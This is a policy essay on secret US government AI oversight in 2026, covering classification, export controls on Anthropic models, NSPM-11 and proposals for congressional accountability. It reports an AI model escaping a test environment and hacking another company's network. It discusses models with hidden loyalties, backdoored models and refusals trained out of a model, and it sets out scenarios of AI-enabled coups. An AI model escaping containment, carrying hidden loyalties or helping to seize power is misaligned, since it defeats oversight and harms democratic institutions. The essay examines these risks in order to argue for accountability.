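- If it is unclassified but unpublished, officials have simply not released it. An employee who told a reporter could lose her job but would be unlikely to face charges under the Espionage Act.
- If it is commercially confidential, a company has usually given it to the government in confidence. Officials may not pass it on, but the company can normally publish it.

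### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on June 2, 2026, and the Federal Register published it as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order told officials to develop "a classified benchmarking process" that measures how well AI models can do tasks such as breaking into computers. The director of the National Security Agency, after consulting White House advisers and other agencies, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order does not otherwise define the term. A company cannot tell from the order whether its model is covered, so it has to ask the government.

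The government has a good reason to classify the tests themselves, because a list of the hacking tasks that most worry the agency would help attackers. It is harder to see why the government could not describe the threshold in general terms.

The order also told officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government would help choose those partners. The order sets no limit on how long the public might wait after the partners get the model, though some accounts describe the period as 30 days before public release.

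The order says that nothing in this part authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This does not stop officials from restricting a model under another law, as the Commerce Department did ten days later.

Government testing of AI models was not very open before the order either. According to the Congressional Research Service, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, already had agreements to test Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, but these did not provide for public transparency. In June the administration reportedly told a Commerce Department testing body to stop publishing reports on what leading models could do (Hsiao 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). If so, officials probably chose to withhold unclassified information.

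### The export controls on Anthropic

Claude Fable 5 was the public version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 (Brennan Center, 2026). At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, three days after Fable 5 became available, the Commerce Department sent the letter that took it offline, according to ChinaTalk.

The department used its power over exports to order Anthropic to suspend both models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees. The order could cover people inside the United States because American export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner there as an export. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, and within hours it disabled both models for everyone. According to the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) from Senator Schiff's office, the department cited a national security concern that it did not disclose. The concern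 was later described as a narrow "jailbreak", a way of getting around a model's safety restrictions.

The company and the department then negotiated in private. On June 26 the department let a defined set of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and both models were available again on July 1.

These controls were hard to hide because Anthropic's customers lost a product they were already using. The evidence for the controls was not public, so customers could not judge whether a narrow jailbreak justified shutting down two models worldwide. If the department had instead stopped Anthropic from releasing Fable 5, outsiders might not have noticed.

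### GPT-5.6

OpenAI previewed its next model, GPT-5.6, to officials before its planned release. On June 26 it launched the model only for a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes the company as saying it was doing this "at their request". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given the company "the green light" for a broad release.

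The public knows about this request mainly because OpenAI disclosed it. The government published no order that anyone could challenge. According to PYMNTS, Saif Khan, a former technology adviser in the Biden administration, told Politico that approval now depended on an "opaque, almost vibes-based system". He blamed a lack of preparation and expert staff.

### The unpublished framework

Officials met the August 1 deadline for finishing the voluntary framework, but the White House would not disclose what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). On August 4 officials briefed several AI companies. The framework excludes open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, and encourages companies to share covered models as close to their public release as possible (Coleman, 2026, *Coleman's AI Policy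 Update (August 3–7, 2026)*).

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" in Fortune (2026), which reported that it was unclear whether the administration was protecting national security or just did not want advice from outsiders. A columnist at Semafor thought it more likely that the government did not yet have much to hide. He compared AI to the aeroplanes of the 1920s, but pointed out that nobody approves medicines or tests cars by secret methods.

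Twenty-eight groups, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the liberal Center for American Progress, asked Trump on September 9 to publish the White House AI framework. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they accepted that officials might have to withhold some parts, but argued that sharing the framework only with the largest companies would disadvantage smaller developers.

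Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, had requested the records in August under the Freedom of Information Act. It sued on September 1 (Protect Democracy, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). The government soon handed over 132 pages, but Marcus, in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026), judged that they revealed the framework only "very partly". Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the framework's text, its legal basis, the names of the trusted partners, and the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse.

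In a letter dated October 30, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release anything more and withheld 30 records, or 60 pages, in full. The letter was reported in early November. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) gives the grounds for withholding each one. The table also includes the benchmark and the Commerce Department reports, which were not among those records.

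| Information | Classified? | Other reason for withholding it |
|---|---|---|
| **The benchmark for covered models** | Yes, under the order | None stated |
| **The seven-page framework, dated July 31** | The government says so | A 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; privilege |
| **A draft executive order that discusses legal authority** | The government does not say so | Privilege, including for legal advice |
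| **28 records naming trusted partners** | The government says so | The 2015 law; commercial confidentiality |
| **Commerce Department reports on model capabilities** | No public claim that they are | Officials reportedly ended publication |

There is some reason to doubt the claim that the framework is classified. Trump's order said that the benchmarking process would be classified, but did not say the same about the framework. The letter warns of "grave damage" to national security, a phrase that matches none of the three classification levels. It also says that officials could not release even part of the seven pages, although the framework must contain some routine instructions to companies. A judge could read the document privately and rule on the claim, but Bot Mutiny found no ruling yet.

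If the framework is properly classified, an AI executive who has seen it could go to prison for describing it to a reporter, whereas businesses can normally quote a regulation they dislike and complain about it.

The names of the trusted partners are secret for a commercial reason. The government says it drew them from confidential customer lists, which a company would not want its competitors to see. But without the names, outsiders cannot check whether officials chose hospitals and power companies or the president's political allies.

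### What Congress has asked for

On August 3 five Democratic senators, including Mark Warner of the intelligence committee, sent nine questions to the White House and the State, Treasury and Commerce departments. They asked what the standards were for restricting a model, which laws officials would rely on, and how a company could appeal. They requested an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

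Beyond the release of models, the senators asked whether officials had told developers, "formally or informally", to modify their models, perhaps under threat of export controls, and how the government recorded such demands. A president might be able to influence what a model does with an unrecorded telephone call, without setting up a government program.

The senators accepted that the administration might have acted on real security concerns, noting that in July OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's network. They did not oppose restrictions in general, but they wrote that when Congress delegates a power, such as control over exports, the executive branch must keep Congress informed about how it uses that power.

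About a week after the 30 days ended, the 28 groups were still urging the administration to give policymakers "full access" to the framework, which suggests that Congress did not yet have it. It is unclear from public records how much Congress has received since, because officials could have briefed a few members in secret.

In late October, Representatives Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the senior Democrats on the House Judiciary and Oversight committees, asked about the president's own use of AI. According to press reports, Trump spent hours in December 2025 talking to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, and asked it how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president. *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported that Raskin and Garcia requested a closed briefing by November 11 on the White House's AI contracts,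 security and record-keeping. They argued that the Presidential Records Act covers both what Trump and his staff type into a chatbot and its answers. Because their party was in the minority, they could not issue a subpoena on their own if the White House refused.

### Has the president created a licensing system?

Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, argues that the president has taken control of the release of frontier models "without any explicit statutory authority". In his view, the government's steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step creates one. The government sets a secret standard, sees the models first, helps choose who gets them next, and has shown that it can take a model off the market. For example, he says, a White House could secretly let the Republican National Committee use a new model before an election but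 not the Democratic National Committee.

Critics on the right have made a similar argument. A writer at the Foundation for American Innovation said in *What Should Be Done* (2026) that he had predicted the order would create "a de facto involuntary licensing" system, and that events had proved him right.

Conner's charge is too broad in Anthropic's case. The Commerce Department used a power that Congress had delegated, although the senators called it rarely used, and Conner concedes that the action may have been legitimate. The charge fits the GPT-5.6 case better. The government does not need a statute to ask a company for a favour, but OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic and may have felt pressure to agree.

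Just Security argues that courts would immediately block a mandatory permit system that lacked plausible support in a statute. That is probably true, but only if a company refuses the government's request and sues. The letter to Protect Democracy gives Conner's argument some further support. When asked for records of the framework's legal basis, the government identified only a draft executive order from May, which it withheld.

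The order also has merits. The Congressional Research Service writes that a review before release may help agencies learn sooner about vulnerabilities and ways to abuse a model, although the review is voluntary and leaves gaps if major developers decline. Some people in Washington told KEYT that officials were right to stay flexible, because formal rules might soon be out of date.

These are good reasons to test models before release and to revise the rules often, but they do not explain why the rules have to be secret. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) listed basic facts the public still did not know, including which models the framework covers and whether companies may share a covered model with foreign governments.

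### NSPM-11

Executive Order 14409 mostly covers models that companies sell to everyone. Three days after that order, Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI used by the military and the intelligence agencies, which replaced a 2024 Biden memorandum. The White House published the main text, which directs agencies to put the most advanced commercial models into use "without delay".

The memorandum also lets agencies "develop AI technologies internally" if a commercial product is unsuitable for security or mission reasons. It does not limit how powerful such a system may be, and the agencies themselves would presumably decide whether a product is unsuitable.

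The memorandum also ordered a plan, due within 90 days, for high-security "advanced AI computing facilities" and a site to test AI for national security uses. Both depend on money from Congress, so appropriators could ask about their purpose. Another provision directs agencies to help willing AI companies with security, including by vetting their staff. Vetting could keep out foreign spies, but it could also give officials some influence over who works on a private company's models.

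Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable an AI system they depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This addresses the military's worry about relying on a supplier like Anthropic. But if a company's contract contained such a clause and it discovered that officials were using its model to spy on Americans, it could not lawfully cut them off. It could refuse to supply the next version, but it would risk being excluded as Anthropic was.

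Agencies are supposed to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against these policies. An agency head can grant an exception for up to a year but must report it to two of the president's advisers. The memorandum does not require any report to Congress.

The memorandum forbids using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unlawful surveillance, and makes commanders and agency heads responsible for obeying these prohibitions "at every level of command". EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) calls the memorandum's references to civil liberties "lip service".

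That criticism is a little harsh, because the ban gives an honest official something to cite when a superior asks for illegal surveillance. But the chain of command ends with the president, so the ban would do little against an illegal order from him. Like the classification order, the memorandum creates no rights enforceable in court. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* is more mixed, with two experts finding strengths as well as gaps.

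The memorandum also promised a classified annex on "sensitive national security issues" by September 3. There appears to be no public report that the government issued it, but officials would not have to announce a classified document, so it may well exist. Biden's memorandum had a classified annex too. The new annex might contain only details about foreign AI programs, or it might change how the public rules apply in practice.

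Congress may have to insist on seeing a secret presidential directive. In 2018 Trump signed a secret memorandum on military operations in cyberspace, and the White House resisted showing it to Congress. Lawmakers had to use the next year's defence law to require the White House to let the defence committees read it.

### The Genesis Mission

The largest publicly announced federal AI program is the Energy Department's Genesis Mission. Trump created it by executive order in November 2025 and compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. The order requires the department to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data, and to use them to train AI models and run AI agents to speed up research. It covers models for particular fields of science, which are narrower than frontier models such as Claude or GPT.

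NSPM-11 also tells the energy secretary to use the Genesis Mission to build AI capabilities for national security, partly by working with companies, but does not explain what those capabilities are. Because the Energy Department also designs nuclear weapons, some of this work could involve Restricted Data, which the responsible committees would have a right to hear about. For other work, the 2025 order requires the energy secretary to report to the president every year and does not mention a report to Congress.

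The Genesis Mission would have advantages as a cover for a secret frontier project because it already has large computers, cleared scientists and agreements with leading AI companies. Its drawbacks are that the laboratories employ thousands of people, Congress follows their budgets closely, and the energy secretary cannot stop the department's inspector general from investigating.

### Evidence of a secret government project

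The president has told agencies they may build AI internally, ordered a plan for secure places to run it, and promised a classified annex that might explain what those places are for. These steps are weak evidence that the government is secretly building a frontier model of its own, because an ordinary program to bring AI into national security work would need them too. The orders, letters and court records described here do not show that a secret project exists.

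NSPM-11 also suggests that the government would rather adapt commercial models than train its own. An agency could take a copy of a leading company's model, retrain it on secret data and run it on a classified network. That would cost far less than building a frontier model from scratch, and employees at the company that made the original might never learn how the agency had changed it.

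## Could a president or small group capture a secret AI project?

The argument that a president or small group could capture a secret frontier AI project rests on four premises:

1. Anyone who seizes or abuses power on a large scale has needed many people to cooperate, and AI may be able to do those people's work.
2. AI systems may be loyal to whoever directs them, and carry out orders that a person would refuse.
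3. Classification limits who knows what the systems are doing.
4. Officials can delay or remove the checks on secret programs.

If all four are true, the people in charge of the project could use it for their own ends before anyone outside could stop them.

The third and fourth premises are mostly true already. A special access program may be open to only a few dozen people. The complaint about Tulsi Gabbard took more than eight months to reach even the Gang of Eight, and Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general without the notice the law requires.

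The first two premises are partly predictions, and how much AI they require depends on what the president wants to do. A coup would need AI that could replace or defeat soldiers, but spying on opponents would need far less. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) points out that AI sharply reduces the cost and labour of mass surveillance. Governments have legal powers they rarely use in full because they lack the staff. With enough AI labour, a president could have agencies check every political opponent for minor breaches of regulations, and much of this might be lawful. Small groups have sometimes carried out secret operations without AI, as Oliver North and his colleagues did in the Iran-Contra affair.

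### Three routes to a coup

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes the extreme case in detail. Forethought is a research organisation that studies how societies might handle very advanced AI. The paper starts from the fact that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but soldiers rarely attempt one in a mature democracy, because they are loyal to its institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. AI could remove this protection in three ways.

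The first is an AI workforce that openly obeys one leader. For example, a military under pressure from a foreign rival might replace soldiers with robots and train them to follow both the law and the head of state, without deciding which comes first when the two conflict. A president has a respectable reason to insist on obedience, since the Constitution makes the president commander in chief. Replacing part of the army could be enough, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the armed forces did not intervene.

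AI systems could also have hidden loyalties, appearing to serve an institution while working for one person. Someone who controlled one such generation of models could have it build the same loyalty into the next. Forethought imagines a government project whose director, Nathan Reeves, replaces his researchers with AI and does this. The military then buys drones that his systems have designed, and Reeves uses combat robots to surround the White House. Because the president is the victim in this scenario, presidents also have a reason to want outside checks on such a project. Anthropic's 2024 experiment, in which a model wrote insecure code when given a particular year, showed that a crude version of a hidden loyalty is possible. Forethought thought in 2025 that giving a prominent model a hidden loyalty without anyone noticing would still be very difficult.

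The third route is exclusive access to AI that is much better than everyone else's at hacking, designing weapons or planning strategy. In one scenario, only a president and a few officials have access to the best hacking models. The president hacks the military's robots and uses them to impose martial law. In a slower scenario, a head of state uses AI to win elections by large margins, sue opponents selectively and stage a cyberattack that he blames on a foreign power. He invokes emergency powers and eventually dissolves the legislature.

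Classification would most help a president or small group gain exclusive access to a model, because access lists are designed to restrict use to a few officials. It could also keep out independent auditors who might detect a hidden loyalty in the model. It would do less to conceal a robot army, because the soldiers the robots replaced would notice.

All three routes require AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development and cyber offence, and that can also do physical work. The first two also require governments or armed forces to be using it widely. The argument does not depend on there being a single leading AI project, or on developers being able to make AI reliably do what they intend. Davidson and his co-authors wrote in April 2025 that existing systems fell far short of this. The gap has narrowed since, most obviously in hacking, as the July 2026 break-in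 by OpenAI's models showed. But no military has replaced most of its soldiers with machines, so a coup by robots is a more distant danger than the misuse of a hacking or surveillance model.

Concentrated control of AI doesn't have to end badly. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that anyone who predicts catastrophe from it must explain how the influence it gives becomes harmful and why the available ways to correct it would fail. That is a fair demand, and both points are easier to explain for a modest abuse of power than for a coup.

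### Hypothetical: a hacking model and a governor's email

Suppose a president wants damaging information about an opposition governor who is running for president. The Defense Department legitimately needs a model that finds weaknesses in its networks.

| Month | What happens | Lawful? | Who outside the project could object? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | The president orders the secretary of defense to adapt a commercial model to test military networks | Yes | Nobody outside knows |
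| **1** | The secretary notifies the defence committees of a new special access program for "network defence" | Yes | The committees, but the purpose sounds reasonable |
| **4** | Engineers retrain a copy of the model so that it no longer refuses to break into computers | Yes | Nobody; the company that supplied it cannot see the work |
| **8** | The president adds three White House aides to the access list and lets them instruct the model directly | Probably | Nobody; the law requires no new notice |
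| **12** | The model now does most of the analysis, and managers cut the list from 400 people to 60 | Yes, unless they are punishing critics | Nobody |
| **14** | An aide has the model break into the governor's email without a warrant | No | The governor, if she discovers it |
| **15** | An engineer finds the break-in in the model's logs, and a manager classifies the entry to hide it | No; the classification order forbids this | Nobody yet |
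| **16** | The engineer tells the Defense Department's inspector general | Yes | The inspector general |

Everything before month 14 is probably lawful and has a decent explanation. A model that refuses to attack computers cannot test their defenses. The White House may want to see a new capability itself, and managers ought to revoke access for people who no longer need it. Someone reviewing any one of these decisions would have little reason to stop it, but together they put a hacking tool under the control of a few political aides.

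Members of Congress are the first outsiders to hear about the program, but they hear in month 1, when there is nothing to object to. The inspector general is the first outsider who can object to the abuse itself, in month 16, two months after the crime. The governor might have found out sooner if her staff had detected the intrusion, but they would still have had to work out who was responsible. The company that supplied the model would be unlikely to help, because, as Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* points out, government contracts often forbid AI companies to keep any record of how officials use their models.

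The secretary could then halt the inspector general's investigation on national security grounds. Each official has 30 days to notify Congress, so the committees might not get an explanation until month 18. By then the governor's emails could have been in the newspapers for weeks.

This version is fairly optimistic because someone reports the break-in. The engineer happens to be one of the 60 people left on the list, can read the logs, and is willing to rely on whistleblower laws that might not protect her career. If managers had removed her in month 12, or given only the aides access to the logs, the inspector general would probably never have learned of the break-in.

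### How many people can keep the secret

It is intuitive that a secret is safer with 60 people than with 400. The physicist David Robert Grimes tried to measure this effect. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, wanted to show that hoaxes on the scale of a faked moon landing would soon fall apart. He estimated the probability L that someone exposes a secret within t years as:

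L = 1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

N is the number of people who know the secret, and p is each person's probability of exposing it in a given year, on purpose or by accident. The probability that nobody exposes it that year is (1 − p)^N. Subtracting this from 1 gives the probability of at least one leak that year, which the formula uses as a constant rate over t years.

Grimes's preferred value of p was about 4 in a million. He also calculated a value about 60 times higher from one of his cases. Over three years, the two values give these results:

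| People who know | Chance of exposure if p is about 4 in a million | Chance of exposure if p is about 245 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| **60** | Less than 0.1% | 4% |
| **1,000** | 1% | 48% |
| **125,000** | 70% | 95% |

About 125,000 people worked on the Manhattan Project at its peak, but most did not know they were helping to build a bomb. N should include only people who understand enough to expose the secret, which is why compartments and need-to-know rules matter. An engineer who maintains the computers for a secret AI project may not know that someone is using the model against a governor.

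The value of p is weak evidence, because Grimes derived it from only three cases:

- the NSA's PRISM program of internet surveillance, which Edward Snowden exposed
- the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated
- misleading forensic work at the FBI

Grimes assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did, and solved the formula for p. For PRISM he used six years and 30,000 people, the NSA's entire staff, most of whom probably knew nothing about the program. If only 300 had known, p would be about 100 times higher. Grimes chose high numbers to give conspirators the benefit of the doubt, but applying his p to 1,000 people who all know the secret underestimates the chance of exposure.

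The sample is also biased in the opposite direction, because it includes only secrets that came out. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, argues that nobody can know how many secrets have been kept. Grimes accepted that this might make his p too high, but thought his generous head counts more than made up for it. He may be right, but three very different cases aren't enough to tell.

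Hagen, drawing on work by the philosopher M R. X. Dentith, notes that the people who exposed these secrets had not plotted to keep them. Frederic Whitehurst, for example, had taken no part in the bad science he reported at the FBI laboratory. An access list is designed to exclude people like him, who work nearby and might notice something wrong. That could make p lower for a special access program than for an ordinary office.

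Under the formula, any leak also ends the secret. But the Tuskegee study continued for decades even though its researchers published their work in medical journals. Hagen argues that conspirators often need secrecy only until they get what they want. The aides in the hypothetical need it only until the election.

Grimes's *Correction* (2016), published five weeks after the paper, fixed the formula for cases in which the number of people in a conspiracy changes over time. The results for a constant number, including those in the table, still stand. The original formula let the chance of exposure fall as members died, but under the corrected one it can only rise or level off. This matters if AI gradually replaces a project's staff, because engineers who leave still know what they saw. Replacing them limits how many people learn about later abuses but does not remove the risk that earlier ones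 will be exposed.

Despite these problems, the model gives a reasonable idea of what AI could change. A project that still needs thousands of informed engineers will probably have trouble hiding a serious abuse for long. A project that needs only 60 might be able to hide one. The choice of p matters less for a group that small, because both values make exposure within three years unlikely.

### Visible data centres and rival models

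Some critics would say that nobody can hide a frontier AI project. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* considers a project in which the government consolidates private companies' computing power and spends as large a share of national income as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program did at its peak. It estimates that such a project could complete a training run of 2 × 10^29 calculations by the end of 2027. People would notice the orders for chips, the demand for electricity, and the companies that had lost control of their computers.

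This is a good objection to secretly building a frontier model from scratch, but it is much weaker against secretly misusing one, because a data centre looks the same from outside whatever its models are doing. In 1943, Senator Truman knew about the Manhattan Project's plant in Washington State but did not learn what it was for. The president in the hypothetical doesn't need a new facility, because the model is a retrained copy of a commercial one and could run on computers the department already rents.

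Another objection is that rival companies have models of similar quality, so no president could get far ahead of everyone else. Competition does help. A governor's staff could use a commercial model to find the weaknesses in her email system before the president's aides did, and agencies could use one company's model to check another's for hidden loyalties. But there are few rivals. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces in 2025. A president who wanted to control the best models would need to influence only a few companies, all of which have sold or offered their models to the government.

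Rivals would also matter less if the government merged their work into one project. Outsiders would have no comparable model to check the project's systems against, and no competitors would push the project to share its best capabilities. Even without a merger, a lead of a few months could become important if AI did most AI research, because the leading project might improve much faster than the others. Forethought considers the risk of a coup significantly higher with a single project, but still serious with several.

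### Officials and models that refuse

People do refuse illegal orders. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, several military commanders refused his orders, and Forethought thinks they probably prevented something much worse. Many American officers and civil servants would presumably do the same. But they can refuse only if someone needs their help. In the hypothetical, the aide orders a model, rather than a person, to break into the governor's email.

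The AI model itself might refuse to help a president or small group capture the project. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values that Anthropic wants its models to have, and Anthropic uses it in training. According to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay in the *California Law Review*, the constitution compares Claude to a soldier who might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, and tells Claude not to help concentrate power illegitimately even if Anthropic asks. OpenAI has also said, in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), that it does not want a few people to control AI.

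Tests suggest that current models are not very reliable at refusing to help people seize power. In *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) sent 24 American and Chinese models hundreds of requests from imaginary users who wanted to gain power or reduce someone else's. When the user wanted to gain power at someone else's expense, the models refused 23.6% of the time on average. The refusal rate rose from 13.8% when the loser was an individual to 41.3% when it was a whole society.

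Refusal was not always the right answer in these tests, because the requests did not mention any illegal methods and some described ordinary ambitions, such as taking over a rival's position at work. The researchers also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, which may have changed the results. They did not ask any model to help with a coup. A model might refuse a blatant request to overthrow the government but still help with a series of smaller steps towards it.

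AI models might be less likely to refuse a request that is justified on national security grounds. In one example from *ABench* (2026), the model plays a police captain whose governor wants voters in border counties to pass a security check before they can vote. The model is asked to argue for replacing universal suffrage with these checks. Most models failed to recognise that this would violate the right to vote. Claude Haiku 4.5 did best and refused. One example is weak evidence, but a president's aides would almost certainly justify their requests in a similar way.

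Refusals can also protect people in power. *Blind Refusal* (2026) reports that models refuse to help users evade rules even when the rules are unjust or illegitimate. Such a model might refuse to help an engineer get around an improper secrecy rule but still carry out the orders of the official who imposed it.

The main weakness of relying on models to refuse is that whoever controls a model can retrain it. Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* describes Claude's constitution as a tool for shaping the model's behaviour, not a binding commitment or a source of legal liability. No law would stop the Defense Department from training the refusals out of its own copy if its contract allowed this. A company could forbid it by contract, but a company that insists on restrictions risks being excluded, as Anthropic was. Refusals are therefore more useful against an official who can misuse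 a model but not change it than against the people who run the project.

### Theft, and the alternative of private labs

The best argument for secrecy is that foreign governments want to steal frontier models. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes how the Manhattan Project separated its working groups and monitored their communications, and reports that some experts think advanced models could become as strategically important as nuclear weapons. If that is right, publishing a model's weights or the details of its security could be disastrous. Forethought accepts that a centralised project might be harder to steal from and might reduce the pressure on companies to race.

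These are good reasons to protect the weights, but not to hide who may use the model, what they may use it for, or what it has done recently. Forethought distinguishes the risk of a small group seizing power from the risk of a capability spreading to terrorists or hostile states. Giving one person exclusive access makes the risk of a seizure of power very high. Sharing access with several trusted bodies, such as auditors and members of Congress from both parties, greatly reduces that risk while keeping the capability away from the public.

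Everyone who learns about a project could still leak something, so oversight does raise the risk of leaks, though the increase may be small. If Grimes's model is roughly right, telling 50 more people about a project that 1,000 already know about would raise the chance of a leak by about a twentieth. Extreme secrecy could also backfire politically. A writer in Lawfare argues that secret, centralised AI development would concentrate power in a few hands and make the public more suspicious of AI.

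A private company might be an even worse place for such power than the government. Voters cannot remove a chief executive, and a company has no inspector general or congressional committee to watch it. Forethought thinks the leaders of AI projects are the people most likely to give models hidden loyalties, and one of its scenarios ends with a chief executive using tiny drones to seize the capital. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in the *IV. The Project* chapter of Situational Awareness that the government would start its own project once enough leading scientists recognised what AI was about to become. Someone who fears chief executives more than presidents might welcome this.

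This objection is strong. Under the ordinary rules, a government project would formally have more outside supervision than a company working alone. But a company cannot normally send its critics to prison for describing its work, and it has no army, police or spies. Its staff can resign and join a competitor. A president who captured an AI project would have the model as well as all the powers of the government.

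The objection also makes the choice seem clearer than it is, because a president could direct a private company's work without setting up a government project. A president who wanted to avoid supervision might prefer this arrangement to a fully private lab or an official secret program, although the company's employees could speak more freely than people with clearances.

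## Proposals to keep a secret AI project accountable

Most AI bills now in Congress would regulate companies but do much less to supervise officials who direct a company's work or run their own secret project. Several senators, former officials and researchers have suggested ways to supervise those officials.

### Secrecy rules that a president can rewrite

In 1997 the Moynihan Commission, chaired by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, made a classification law its first recommendation. Congress would set the principles, and the president would still write the detailed procedures. Before classifying anything, officials would have to weigh the public benefit of disclosing it, which Obama's classification order does not require. Moynihan introduced a bill along these lines, and a Senate committee approved a version in 1998, but it never became law. J. William Leonard renewed the call for a law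 in his 2026 essay for The Steady State, arguing that both classification and clearances must be free of partisan abuse.

Putting the ban on hiding crimes into a statute would stop a president from repealing it overnight. But a manager could still classify the log entry about the governor's email and say that it revealed what the model could do. The law would achieve little unless someone outside the project, such as a judge or a board like the one that reviewed the Kennedy records, could test that explanation. Reviewing secrets afterward would slow the project only a little, whereas requiring a board to approve each one in advance would be unworkable.

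Congress could also turn the limits in NSPM-11, Trump's memorandum on military and intelligence AI, into law. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, says Congress should enact the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance and the revised rules on autonomous weapons once they are ready, and fund independent evaluation. In the same piece, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, reports growing concern that parts of the administration might not feel bound by rules that Congress sets.

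Copying the ban on unlawful surveillance into a statute would change little, because such surveillance is already illegal. Congress would have to define what officials may not do with a model. For example, it could forbid agencies from buying Americans' personal data from brokers and having a model search it without a warrant. It could also require agencies to report exceptions to NSPM-11's contracting rules to Congress as well as to the president's advisers. Neither change would slow ordinary military work much.

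### Committees that learn too little

Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November 2026, and AI has become an issue in the contest to lead the Senate. Chris Van Hollen, who is challenging Chuck Schumer for the job, wants a bipartisan joint committee on AI (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*). A November 19 letter from Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026) asked both men to consider a Senate select committee with the "power and resources" to keep up with the technology. Senator Ben Ray Luján had made a similar proposal in September (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*).

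To supervise a secret project, the committee would need the right to be kept "fully and currently informed", as the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had. The chambers can create committees without the president's signature, but requiring agencies to keep a committee informed takes a law, which the president could veto. The right would matter in practice. *Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China* (2026) reports that in September Schumer, who belongs to the Gang of Eight as Democratic leader, was still asking for a classified briefing for all senators on how the administration tests powerful models.

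Members would also need staff who could judge what officials told them. Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment until 1995, and Forethought suggests reviving it. Executive agencies vet congressional staff for clearances, so a president could hold up the committee's work by delaying clearances, though a law could set a deadline for them. A committee with 20 members and 20 cleared specialists would only modestly increase the number of people who could leak, but it might become as attached to the program it oversaw as the atomic committee did.

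The new majorities will have subpoena power in January even if Congress creates no new committee. Subpoenas are most useful when members already know what to ask for, as they did with the boat strikes.

### Restrictions on models without public reasons

The Center for American Progress wants Congress to require disclosure and court review whenever the government restricts a model, whatever legal power it uses. It also suggests letting Congress override a restriction. Under *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Congress can undo an executive decision only by passing a new law, so a president could veto the override.

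The most detailed attempt to regulate such restrictions is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. It would let the commerce secretary halt or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The procedure would be:

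1. The secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days. The company normally gets notice first, but the secretary can skip this if the danger is too urgent.
2. The company has 10 days to request a hearing, and the secretary must decide within 30 days of the request.
3. To continue the restriction, the secretary must make a written finding and issue a final order, which lasts 90 days and requires a new finding for each renewal. The secretary must publish it, but may redact it for national security.
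4. The company can challenge the final order in the federal trial court in Washington.

The commerce and judiciary committees would receive every order within three days, with a classified annex if necessary. No federal official, "including the President", could use any other method to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk.

That clause does limit presidential power, but whether it applies depends on the reason officials give. Officials could say an order like the one against Anthropic in June was about espionage or foreign policy, and use export controls as before. A company that agreed to an informal request, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6, would also have to be willing to sue.

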